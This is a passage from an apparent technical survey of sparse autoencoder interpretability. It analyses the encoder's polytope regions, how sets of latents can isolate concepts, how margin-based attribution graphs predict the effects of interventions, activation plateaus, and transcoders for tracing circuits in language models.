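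All the boundaries come from the encoder, because an SAE's decoder is a single affine step with no thresholds. In the deeper autoencoders that Cosentino and colleagues studied, the decoder has nonlinear layers and also divides the space of codes into regions. Because an SAE's decoder is affine, finding the best decoder for a fixed encoder is ordinary linear regression, as Budd and colleagues point out.

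The selection rules differ in how the output changes at a boundary. A ReLU latent's value shrinks to zero as x approaches its boundary, so the output is continuous and its slope changes by $u_i w_i^T$. A JumpReLU latent has a value of about τ just before it switches off, so the output jumps by $\tau u_i$.

### An example in the plane

Take a JumpReLU SAE with three latents, whose scores on a point $(x_1, x_2)$ are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_1 - x_2$. Let the threshold be 0.5, the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5), and all biases zero. Three latents have eight conceivable patterns, but the three scores always add up to zero, so they cannot all exceed 0.5. The other seven patterns all occur. With $s = x_1 + x_2$, they are:

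| Latents on | Region | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| none | $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.5$, $s \ge -0.5$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| 1 | $x_1 > 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.5$, $s \ge -0.5$ | $(x_1, 0)$ |
| 2 | $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 > 0.5$, $s \ge -0.5$ | $(0, x_2)$ |
| 3 | $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.5$, $s < -0.5$ | $(s/2, s/2)$ |
| 1 and 2 | $x_1 > 0.5$, $x_2 > 0.5$ | $(x_1, x_2)$ |
| 1 and 3 | $x_1 > 0.5$, $s < -0.5$ | $(x_1 + s/2, s/2)$ |
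| 2 and 3 | $x_2 > 0.5$, $s < -0.5$ | $(s/2, x_2 + s/2)$ |

The region with no latents on is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5). The SAE returns (0, 0) for every point in it. The other six regions extend to infinity.

At (0.6, 0.1), only latent 1 is on, with value 0.6, and the reconstruction is (0.6, 0). At (0.4, 0.1), latent 1 is 0.4 before thresholding, which is below the threshold, so its value is 0 and the reconstruction is (0, 0). Moving the input by 0.2 therefore changes the reconstruction by 0.6, with 0.1 of the change happening gradually on the way to the boundary and 0.5 happening at the boundary.

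Replacing JumpReLU with ReLU moves all three boundaries so that they pass through the origin. The triangle disappears, leaving six wedges. Both points are now in the wedge where latents 1 and 2 are on, and the SAE reconstructs both exactly.

### TopK and power diagrams

Whether a TopK latent is on depends on the scores of all the others, so it has no threshold of its own. The polytope for a set S of K latents contains the points where every latent in S outscores every latent outside S. Each comparison again gives a half-space. With 25,000 latents and K = 65, there are about 1.6 million comparisons (65 × 24,935), though most are redundant.

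Budd and colleagues showed that these polytopes have a known geometric form. A Voronoi diagram divides a space by nearest point, as one might divide a city among its fire stations. A power diagram gives each point a weight and subtracts it from the squared distance, so points with larger weights claim more space. A K-th order power diagram groups locations by which K points are nearest in this adjusted sense, ignoring their order. The polytopes of a TopK SAE form exactly such a diagram. The point for latent i is its encoder row $w_i$, and its weight is $\alpha_i = 2b_i + \lVert w_i \rVert^2$. Expanding the square shows why:

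$$\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2 - \alpha_i = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Since $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every latent, the K latents with the smallest adjusted distances are the K with the highest scores.

Conversely, any K-th order power diagram with one point per latent comes from some TopK encoder. One could therefore choose the regions first and calculate the encoder weights from them. However, the polytopes can't be chosen independently, because each is also a cell of an ordinary power diagram and its centre is the mean of the encoder rows of its K active latents.

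At the boundary between two TopK polytopes, latents i and j have the same score s, and crossing the boundary replaces i with j. The output jumps by $s(u_j - u_i)$, which is large if s is large and the decoder vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$ are very different.

Every TopK polytope is convex, but the full region where a given latent is on may not be. In the planar example, with a bias of 5 added to each of the three latents' scores and K = 2, the scores at (−1, −2) are 4, 3 and 8, so latent 1 is on. At (−1, 3), they are 4, 8 and 3, so latent 1 is on again. At the midpoint, (−1, 0.5), they are 4, 5.5 and 5.5, so latent 1 is off. A TopK latent can therefore be on in a more complicated region than a ReLU latent, although both have one encoder row and one bias.

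### Between k-means and local PCA

Budd and colleagues use the regions to compare SAEs with two older methods, one of which is k-means clustering. Seen as an autoencoder, k-means maps every point in a region to the mean of that region's data. An SAE can do better because its output varies with x inside each region.

They then asked what the most accurate autoencoder would be if each region could have any affine map of a given rank. The answer combines clustering with PCA. In region i, it returns the mean $\bar{x}_i$ plus a correction along the directions $\xi^i_1, \xi^i_2, \dots$ in which that region's data vary most:

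$$G(x) = \bar{x}_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{K_i} \big(\xi^i_\ell \cdot (x - \bar{x}_i)\big)\,\xi^i_\ell$$

If each direction adds a penalty of λ, the best $K_i$ is the number of directions along which the data's variance within the region exceeds λ. Regions where the data vary in many ways therefore get more directions.

On any given set of regions, no SAE can have a lower value of this loss. Budd and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs with 80 latents on 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters. The SAEs had lower errors than k-means with three clusters, but higher errors than the PCA method on the same clusters. This is an illustration rather than evidence about language models, because a dictionary almost as large as the dataset is unusual.

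The PCA method gains its accuracy by using separate directions in each region. Entry 1 of its code might measure the length of a whisker in one region and the angle of a roof in another, so an entry's meaning in one region can't be inferred from its meaning in another. Each SAE latent has the same encoder row, bias and decoder vector in every polytope where it is on.

For compositionality, this difference matters more than the accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 features with exactly five present at a time, a local PCA autoencoder with one region per combination and five directions per region would use about 376 million directions, while an SAE could use 100. Someone who knew those 100 latents could also interpret a polytope containing no training examples, by checking which latents are on.

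So the objection that polytopes do not combine does not fully apply to the encoder's polytopes. Each one has a list of parts, the latents active in it, and neighbouring polytopes differ by a known part. Latents are better parts than polysemantic neurons only to the extent that they are monosemantic, which depends on the dictionary and does not follow from the geometry.

### Latents as sets of inputs

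People usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it, so they are interpreting a region rather than a direction. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by defining both concepts and latents as sets of inputs. The concept "tench" (a kind of fish) is the set of activation vectors from pictures of tench, and a latent is the set of activation vectors that activate it. A latent represents a concept well if the two sets are nearly the same.

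On this view, the set for one latent is often too broad, because a half-space may contain several unrelated concepts. The region for a full activation pattern tends to be too narrow, because it fixes the state of every latent, including thousands unrelated to the concept. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the region where a chosen subset of latents is on, regardless of the other latents. For a ReLU SAE, this region is an intersection of a few half-spaces, so it is convex and normally contains a great many of the encoder's polytopes.

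They worked out when such regions can isolate a concept. Let C be the concept's inputs and D all the other inputs in the data. The convex hull of a set, written Conv, is the smallest convex set that contains it, and a bar over a set adds the points it comes arbitrarily close to. One ReLU latent can be on for all of C and off for all of D exactly when

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

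Several latents can be jointly on for all of C and for none of D exactly when

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$$

The condition for several latents is weaker because different latents can exclude different parts of D. Any half-space that contains C also contains its convex hull, so no choice of latents can exclude a point of D inside that hull. For a point outside the hull, some flat boundary separates it from the hull, and the proof shows that finitely many boundaries suffice for all of D.

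The one-dimensional example from the discussion of boundary density illustrates both conditions. Class A is at 0, and class B is at −2 and 2. No single latent can isolate A, because the hull of B runs from −2 to 2 and contains 0. Two latents with scores 1 − x and 1 + x can isolate A together, because both are on at 0 but only one is on at each of −2 and 2. No set of latents can isolate B by being on together, because the hull of B contains A's only point.

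Combining latents also gives a dictionary many more possible descriptions. A dictionary of 100 latents has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, which makes 166,750 subsets of one to three latents. Most of these subsets need not correspond to anything useful, and in a TopK SAE no more than K latents can be active at once.

Concepts with curved boundaries are harder to capture. Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound, proportional to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$, on the error when m latents approximate a smooth convex region in r dimensions. For r = 3, doubling the number of latents halves the bound, but for r = 21, halving it takes 1,024 times as many latents.

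All these results show only that suitable latents could exist, since they let someone place the latents freely. Training may not find them.

### Tests on clusters, images and reviews

Zhang and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well the latents of trained SAEs isolate concepts. The score combines precision (the share of activating inputs that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's inputs that activate the latents), and it equals 1 only if both are perfect. For each concept, they ranked the latents by their individual F1 scores, then computed the F1 score of the region where the top N were all active.

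With artificial clusters of points in the plane, a single ReLU latent could isolate a cluster on the outer edge perfectly. The theory predicts that a cluster surrounded by others will need several latents. For that cluster, the best ReLU latent scored 0.405 and seven together scored 0.887. With TopK, using three latents raised the score from 0.441 to 0.958. But in one ReLU SAE even the outer cluster needed three latents, which raised its score from 0.475 to 0.996, so a need for several latents may also reflect a poorly trained dictionary. These are the best results out of ten training runs.

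The tests on real data used Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and sentences from Yelp reviews, labelled with the review's star rating. The activation vectors came from existing image and text models. The gains were uneven:

| Data and concept | Best single ReLU latent (F1) | Several ReLU latents (F1) | Latents combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, tench | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| Yelp, one star | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

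The Yelp labels limit what any method could achieve, because a sentence from a one-star review need not be negative.

In very sparse SAEs, combining more latents usually lowered the score, because each latent covered a different portion of the concept and few inputs activated them all. Feature splitting can cause this. If one latent responds to tench in water and another to tench held by an angler, the concept is the union of their regions, and the intersection is nearly empty. Intersecting latents helps when they are too broad, but not when the dictionary has split the concept between them.

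With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 real concepts got their best score from a combination of several latents. But when Zhang and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK SAEs, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single TopK latent. This fits the geometry, since competition with other latents can give a TopK latent a region with several boundaries. The procedure needs labelled examples to choose the latents, so these scores do not show that someone without labels would have found the same combinations.

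They did look for unlabelled combinations in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, by checking whether a short rule could describe the tokens that activate both latents in a pair. For example, one latent responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs related to sorting, and both activated on words such as "add", "insert" and "delete". A rule fitted well in 31% of the regions where both latents were active, but in only 1–4% of the regions where one was on and the other off. Some of the regions where both were active had no apparent meaning. Combinations of latents thus sometimes have meanings that neither latent has alone. This makes the dictionary more expressive, but descriptions of single latents do not always predict what their combination means.

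In a related test on Imagenette, they trained SAEs without any pictures of tench. Combinations of latents learned from the other nine classes still partly detected tench. This is some evidence for compositionality in the sense that matters here, because the latents could be combined to partly cover a class that was missing from the training data.

### What a selection rule assumes about concepts

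A latent can isolate only concepts that fit the shape of the region where it is on. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out the kind of region that each selection rule produces. ReLU and JumpReLU latents are on in half-spaces, so they suit concepts that one flat boundary can separate from everything else. A TopK latent is on in a union of pyramid-shaped regions, which suits concepts that point in different directions. Because K is fixed, TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

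To test the assumption about flat boundaries, they placed six clusters in the plane at 60-degree intervals, alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU latents isolated an outer cluster with an F1 score of 1 but scored at most 0.5 on an inner one. The convex-hull condition explains the failure, because the three outer clusters form a triangle whose sides are 1.5 from the origin, and the inner clusters lie inside it. Any half-space that contains an inner cluster must also contain at least one outer cluster of the same size, so precision cannot exceed about one half and F1 cannot exceed about 0.67.

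Hindupur and colleagues scored latents one at a time, so their result does not rule out isolating an inner cluster with several latents together. The condition for several latents allows this, because each cluster is compact and contains no others. But a single ReLU latent cannot be expected to correspond to a single concept.

To test the assumption about K, they built five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the number of dimensions in which it varied, because the affine map on each polytope has rank at most K. The other SAEs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster. K = 65 may therefore be too large for some activation vectors in a language model and too small for others.

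They also designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both assumptions. For each latent, its encoder calculates the squared distance from x to a learned point instead of a score. It turns these distances into nonnegative values that add up to 1, giving zero to latents whose points are far from x. SpaDE's top F1 score was 1 on both inner and outer clusters. It also had the most monosemantic latents of the four designs for all ten image classes in a vision model, DINOv2, though the SAEs in that test had only 200 latents.

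SpaDE seems to give up some compositionality for this. Its latent values add up to 1, so the reconstruction is a weighted average of decoder vectors (plus any constant), and adding a second concept lowers the weight on the first. In a standard SAE, the blue latent and the square latent can both be fully active on a blue square. Hindupur and colleagues tested only mutually exclusive concepts, so their experiments could not detect this weakness. They do not claim that SpaDE is the best design in general, and they found that it can split one cluster among several specialised latents.

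*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same contrast in terms of the outputs. When concepts are directions, reconstructions lie in the cone of all sums of decoder vectors with non-negative strengths. When concepts are points, reconstructions lie in a bounded polytope with decoder vectors at its corners. Both shapes are in the output space, whereas the encoder's polytopes divide the input space. In the planar example, the input (2, −3) switches on latents 1 and 3, and its reconstruction is (1.5, −0.5). If that reconstruction were fed back into the encoder, it would switch on only latent 1.

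### How the encoder's polytopes differ from the network's

Cosentino and colleagues note that the regions of a single layer of a piecewise-linear network form a power diagram, as the encoder's polytopes do. But the boundaries come from different weights, so the two sets of regions need not match.

The two-neuron layer in the first section has boundaries at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The JumpReLU SAE above has boundaries at $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_2 = 0.5$ and $x_1 + x_2 = -0.5$. Suppose the layer and the SAE read the same activation vectors. The points (0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1) are in different polytopes of the encoder, but the layer applies the same affine map to both. The points (1.2, 1) and (0.8, 1) are in the same polytope of the encoder, but neuron 1 is on at only one of them.

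The two partitions would coincide if a ReLU SAE copied the layer's input weights and biases into its encoder. Training for sparsity works against this, because if hundreds of the layer's neurons were on, the copy would have an L0 in the hundreds. In transformers, layer normalisation adds another difference. It keeps an activation vector and its double in the same polytope of the layer that receives them, but an SAE trained on the unnormalised vectors can put them in different polytopes. For example, a latent with zero bias and a threshold of 0.5 is off if it scores 0.3 on the original vector, but on for the doubled vector, where it scores 0.6.

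A deeper difference is the purpose of the affine maps. The network's maps carry out its computation, so a change of map from one polytope to the next is a change in what the network computes. An SAE tries to return its input unchanged in every polytope, and a perfect SAE would act as the identity on all the data, whichever latents were on. We therefore learn little from the encoder's maps, and the useful information is in the activation pattern, which lists the latents present. The network's activation patterns are lists of neurons, which people find hard to read. An SAE's polytopes are easier to describe than the network's, but they cannot replace the network's polytopes in an account of how a layer transforms its input.

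Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the two partitions for the same network. The framework of Zhang and colleagues applies to both neurons and latents, but their experiments cover only latents. Budd and colleagues analyse the SAE's regions, as do Hindupur and colleagues, but neither group compares them with the regions of the network the SAE was trained on.

A fairly simple test would count, for many pairs of activation vectors, how many SAE latents and how many neurons in the next layer switch on or off between the two vectors. Both counts would tend to grow with the distance between the vectors, so the test would check whether they are correlated among pairs that are equally far apart. A correlation would suggest that latents tend to switch where the network's own computation changes, even though the SAE's training doesn't involve the next layer. If the counts were unrelated,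 a latent's threshold would describe the dictionary but give no indication of where the network's computation changes.

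## What happens when an intervention crosses a region boundary

Researchers often learn what a latent does by changing its value, for example to zero, and measuring the effect on the next layer's latents and the network's output. This moves the activation vector, which may cross one of the encoder's boundaries or one of the network's. Without a direct comparison of the two sets of boundaries, these interventions are probably the best evidence on whether the encoder's boundaries correspond to anything in the network's own computation.

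### Attribution graphs as first-order predictions

Rerunning the network gives the exact effect of one intervention, while an attribution graph estimates the effects of many at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for single prompts in *Circuit Tracing*, after replacing the network's layers of neurons with transcoders. In *circuit-tracer*, a software library for the method, the nodes of a graph are the input tokens, the active latents, the possible next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

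The same calculation works between two SAEs. A transformer is a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and a layer of neurons. Suppose one SAE reads the residual stream before a block and another reads it after. Let $u_i$ be the decoder vector of latent i in the first SAE and $w_j$ the encoder row of latent j in the second. Let J be the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output entry with respect to each input entry. If latent i's value changes by δ, the activation vector entering the block changes by $\delta u_i$, and the estimated change in latent j's score is

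$$\widehat{\Delta s_j} = \delta\,(w_j \cdot J u_i)$$

The number in brackets is the weight of the edge from i to j. The graph adds these changes to the values of the latents that were on before the intervention and leaves all the others at zero.

This assumes that J stays constant throughout the intervention and that no latent in the second SAE switches on or off. The first assumption requires the block to be affine along the intervention's path. For a layer of ReLU neurons, J is the matrix of the current polytope's affine map, so J stays constant until a neuron switches. The second assumption means that the activation vector stays inside one of the encoder's polytopes.

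*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that the first assumption can fail in transformers because an intervention may change attention patterns, nonlinear gates and normalisation. It recommends using large attribution scores only to choose which connections to test by intervening. The second assumption received less attention until Li's single-author preprint, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), measured how often it fails.

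### How often the selection changes

Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, each pair reading the residual stream before and after one block. Every SAE had 32,768 latents, with 16 or 32 active at a time. For comparison, Li also used one public pair of ReLU SAEs and a set of TopK SAEs that Li trained in eight separate runs. At 512 positions in held-out text, Li multiplied each active latent in the first SAE, one at a time, by 0, 0.5 or 0.9 and computed the exact effect on the second SAE.

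A latent's margin is the distance its score must move, with all other scores held fixed, before the latent switches on or off. Let $\theta_K$ be the K-th largest score, which is the cutoff, and $\theta_{K+1}$ the next largest. For a TopK SAE, the margin of latent j is

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} s_j - \max(\theta_{K+1}, 0) & \text{if latent } j \text{ is on} \\ s_j - \max(\theta_K, 0) & \text{if latent } j \text{ is off} \end{cases}$$

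so it is positive exactly when the latent is on. For ReLU the margin is the score itself, and for JumpReLU it is the score minus the threshold.

Suppose K = 2 and three latents have scores 5, 3 and 2.9. The first two are on, and the margins are 2.1, 0.1 and −0.1. An intervention in the previous layer changes the scores by −0.2, −0.2 and +0.1, giving 4.8, 2.8 and 3. The third latent now replaces the second in the top two. No score moved by more than 0.2, but the second latent's value dropped from 3 to 0 and the third's rose from 0 to 3. The standard attribution graph predicts changes of −0.2, −0.2 and 0, so it misses almost all of the change in the second and third latents.

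On the public TopK pairs, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next SAE in 74% to 89% of cases, and reducing a latent by a tenth did so in 19% to 25%. When the set of active latents changed, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in latent values, on average. On the ReLU pair, at least one latent switched on or off in 69% of cases, but these latents accounted for only 5% of the squared change because a ReLU latent is close to zero when it switches.

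Li therefore proposed the margin graph, which starts from the same estimated score changes but keeps them for every latent, including those that are off, and then applies the selection rule again. In the example it gets all three values right. On real SAEs, Li divided the size of each prediction's error by the size of the true change, so a prediction of no change scores 1. These are the median errors after setting one latent to zero:

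| SAE pair | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The gain comes mostly from repeating the selection. A version that kept the score changes for every latent but used the old cutoff did much worse than the margin graph. Given the correct number of latents that would switch on, a guess based only on how close each latent was to the cutoff picked the right ones 43% of the time on the first pair, compared with 85% for the margin graph's predicted scores.

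Li proved that the margin graph is exact if the block is affine along the intervention, so its remaining error comes from the block's curvature. That curvature seems mild, since averaging derivatives at five points along each intervention and then reapplying the selection rule reduced the median error on Li's own SAEs from 0.017 to less than 0.00001. The abrupt changes therefore came almost entirely from the selection rule. Larger interventions are harder to predict. Setting all 16 active latents on the first pair to zero together gave the margin graph an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631.

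At the scale tested, the margin graph was slower than recomputing the exact answers. For 48 interventions at one position, it took 10.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.9 milliseconds for recomputation.

### Better latent values, worse predictions of the output

Li then tested whether the more accurate latent values also predict the network's behaviour, measured by how strongly Pythia-70M preferred the verb form that agrees with the subject. In the test prompts, a second noun that differs in number from the subject comes just before the verb. For each intervention at layer 3, Li decoded the predicted change in the layer 4 latents, added it to the original activation vector, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting change in preference with the true change.

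Over 4,893 interventions with a sizeable true effect, the margin graph's mean error was 0.285, almost twice the standard graph's 0.146 and higher than the 0.237 from predicting no change. Its error was still 0.269 when given the exact latent values, so poor prediction of the latents was not the cause.

The three-latent example shows how this can happen. Suppose the decoder vectors are the three coordinate axes and the encoder simply reads off the coordinates. The activation vector is (5, 3, 2.9) before the intervention and (4.8, 2.8, 3) after it. The SAE reconstructs the first as (5, 3, 0), with a reconstruction error of (0, 0, 2.9), and the second as (4.8, 0, 3), with an error of (0, 2.8, 0). The reconstruction jumps, and the reconstruction error jumps back by nearly the same amount. Li's test kept the old error, so it included only the first jump:

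| Latent values used | Resulting vector in the example | Distance from the true vector | Mean error in Li's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard graph's | (4.8, 2.8, 2.9) | 0.1 | 0.146 |
| unchanged | (5, 3, 2.9) | 0.3 | 0.237 |
| exact | (4.8, 0, 5.9) | 4.0 | 0.269 |
| margin graph's | (4.8, 0, 5.9) | 4.0 | 0.285 |

The same cancellation appears in measurements on the public TopK pairs, where the decoded change from latents that switched on or off was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the activation vector. The jump at a TopK boundary does not shrink with the intervention, so even a small intervention can produce a large decoded change. Li found the same problem when chaining predictions across two blocks. Passing on the exact change in the middle layer's latents gave an error of 0.996, about as bad as predicting no change, while differentiating directly through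 both blocks gave an error of 0.053.

This suggests that crossing a TopK boundary mainly changes how the SAE divides the network's activation vector between latents and reconstruction error, while the vector itself moves only a short distance. Li's SAEs, trained on the same layers from different random starting points, add some support. Li wrote the vectors of one SAE as sparse combinations of another's and used these to translate attribution graphs between them. The translation recovered 85% of the graph (measured by squared edge weights) when it could use every latent of the second SAE, but only 47% when it could use only the active ones. Restoring the tenth of the inactive latents nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Much of what one SAE represents with active latents is therefore represented partly by latents just below the cutoff in another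 SAE trained on the same network.

The behavioural test covers only one task and one SAE pair on a very small model, Pythia-70M. Li planned a second task but dropped it because the model performed it too poorly. The large jumps depend on the selection rule. On the ReLU pair, the decoded change from latents that crossed zero was only about 0.045 times the change in the activation vector, so a ReLU boundary has little effect on either the reconstruction or the network.

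### Where the network's own boundaries matter

Janiak and colleagues found stable regions in language models, and crossing the edge of one changes the output sharply. Their experiment left open whether neurons switch on or off mostly at those edges.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, examined this in GPT-2 Large, using similar paths between texts that differed only in the last token. A plateau is a stretch of the path on which the output hardly changes. At each step, they counted how many neurons in each later layer had crossed zero since the previous step, and divided that count by the distance the layer's input had moved. This density of crossings rose moderately in nearly all layers at the boundary between two plateaus, and nowhere else on the path. It did not rise for a pair of texts without plateaus.

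The network's polytope boundaries cluster where its output changes fastest, much as Black and colleagues had predicted for boundaries between meanings. This result is stronger than a simple count of neurons switching on or off because it corrects for distance. But it comes from example pairs in one model, and the on/off count is only approximate for GPT-2's GELU neurons.

The experiments also indicate how plateaus arise:

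- They sharpen gradually. The more layers lie between the point of intervention and the point of measurement, the flatter the plateaus and the steeper the boundary.
- They come from the layers of neurons. Holding the neuron layers' outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention layers had little effect.
- They do not require layer normalisation. The version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues removed it gave almost identical curves.

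Many layers can together produce a sharp boundary even if no single layer has one. Let t be the position between the two texts, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³, which pulls t towards the nearer end. A vector that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.22, then 0.12, then 0.04. At the midpoint, each layer multiplies small differences by 1.5, so ten layers multiply them by about 58. A stable region therefore results from many layers, whereas an SAE's polytope comes from one encoder acting on one activation vector.

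### Whether stable regions follow meaning

Besides handmade pairs of prompts, Janiak and colleagues sorted a larger sample of pairs of book passages by the steepest slope on the output curve. Pairs with a gentle curve consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with a very steep point ended in different tokens. For example, a passage about a furniture sale and one about a folk tune both ended in "the" and had a gentle curve.

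This is weaker evidence that stable regions reflect meaning than it first appears, because the two passages have little in common except one word. The experiment changes the activation vector after the first layer, where the last token probably still determines most of it. The curves also show the change in output as a fraction of the total change along the path, so a straight curve could mean either that both prompts lie in one stable region or that the output changes steadily between them with no stable region.

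Whether regions follow meaning may depend on the model as well as the method used to find them. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits a mixture model to activation vectors, which groups them by where they lie rather than by how steady the output is. Its regions mostly follow token type in Gemma-2-2B and meaning in Llama-3.1-8B.

### The shape of a plateau's edge

If the thresholds of latents marked the edges of stable regions, each latent would have its own limit. An activation vector pushed along two latents' directions at once would leave the region only when it reached one of their limits, so a cross-section of the region would look like a square. If the network responded only to the overall size of a push, after adjusting for how sensitive it is to each direction, the cross-section would look like a circle.

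Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where between these extremes real models lie. They rotated early activation vectors towards two directions in varying proportions and recorded the angle at which the response in a late layer passed a threshold. Let x and y be the sizes of the push along the two directions, in units of the push that ends the plateau alone. They fitted the curve

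$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

which is a circle at p = 2 and approaches a square as p grows. Superposition gives a reason to expect p above 2. At p = 2 the response is a quadratic function of the push, which can single out at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, too few for a network in superposition. A network that removes interference should respond more strongly to a push along one feature than to an equally large push spread over several.

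Directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", had a median p of about 2.3 in Gemma-2-9B, with similar values in the five other language models tested. For 33 frequently active latents from a Gemma Scope SAE, the median was 2.19. Random directions and PCA directions had values near 2. SAE decoder vectors therefore seem to match directions that the network treats somewhat differently from others, even though the encoder's thresholds need not match any threshold in the network.

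The effect is small, however. An even mixture of two directions reaches the edge at a distance of $\sqrt{2} \cdot 2^{-1/p}$, which is 1 at p = 2, about 1.05 at p = 2.3 and 1.41 for a square, the shape that independent thresholds would produce. The cross-sections are thus nearly round. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true p is higher, because their directions match the network's features only approximately. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for moderately misaligned ones. Even p = 3.4 gives a distance of only 1.15.

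They also acknowledge that plateaus may have nothing to do with correcting interference between features. Real activation vectors may instead lie near a curved surface, and later layers may pull small departures back towards it. In preliminary attempts, searching for directions with a high p did not recover features, so a high p appears to be necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

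Experiments on artificial activation vectors raise a further doubt about whether latents describe the network's state. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) used starting points that included real activation vectors and sums of SAE latents, pushed each towards a random activation vector, and recorded how soon the response at layer 11 passed a fixed level. The real vectors had plateaus around them, but the sums did not, even when they copied the sparsity and the angles between latents found in real vectors. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that models keep the regions around different real activation vectors apart, whereas artificial vectors generally share one region. Dictionaries are compositional because their latents can be added together, but the network may not handle the resulting vector like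 a real activation.

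## Dictionaries that describe a layer's computation

An SAE before a layer of neurons and another after it show which latents are on before and after the layer, but not how the layer computes the later latents from the earlier ones. A ReLU layer is exactly affine within each of the network's polytopes, so the strength of the connection between an earlier latent and a later one depends on the polytope. In the two-neuron layer from the first section, suppose an earlier latent adds (1, 0) to the input and a later latent has the encoder row (1, 0). Raising the earlier latent's value by 1 raises the later latent's score by 1 in the two polytopes where neuron 1 is on, and has no effect in the other two.

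Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argued in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAEs cannot describe how a layer behaves in general. For example, an experiment on one text might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates some latent after the layer. This would not establish whether English surnames also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish surname latent is sometimes active without it. Averaging over many texts gives a general result, but one that no longer describes any particular text.

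### Transcoders and fixed connections

Dunefsky and colleagues developed an idea that others had proposed but not explored in detail. For a layer with input x and output y, a transcoder has the form

$$y \approx \sum_i z_i(x)\,u_i + b_{dec}, \qquad z_i(x) = \rho(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

A transcoder has the same formula as an SAE, so its encoder defines polytopes in the same way, but the affine map on each polytope approximates the layer's own computation.

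Decoder vectors are added to the residual stream, and later transcoders read from that stream. Latent i in one layer therefore contributes directly to the score of latent j in a later layer by the amount

$$z_i(x)\,(u_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first factor depends on the text, while the second is a fixed number calculated from the transcoders' weights. This fixed number gives the general connection between latents that a pair of SAEs lacks. The formula treats layer normalisation as multiplication by a constant and leaves out effects that pass through attention or other latents. Dunefsky and colleagues extend it to attention layers, but only by holding the attention patterns fixed.

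"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compares transcoders and SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, with 32 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. At a similar L0, each network predicted text at least as well with a transcoder in place of the layer as with an SAE's reconstruction of the layer's output. However, the learning rate was chosen using transcoders only, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

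In a comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, the transcoder had an L0 of 44 and the SAE an L0 of 48, with almost the same loss (3.35 and 3.36). A person who did not know which model each latent came from found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. Of these, 6 transcoder latents and 16 SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context.

Dunefsky and colleagues also used the fixed connections to work out what one GPT-2 small latent responds to, without reading any of the texts that activate it. Its strongest connections came from latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, so they guessed that it responds to semicolons inside academic citations. They then checked the texts, which confirmed the guess.

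*Circuit Tracing* reports that most fixed connections between latents were hard to understand, partly because of interference. Two latents that are never active together can have a large connection that has no effect on real text, and a dictionary with far more latents than dimensions will have many such connections.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Several layers in a row may strengthen the same feature, and separate transcoders then need a latent for it in each layer. The cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* avoids this repetition. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

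$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell}\sum_i z_i^{\ell'}\,u_i^{\ell' \to \ell}$$

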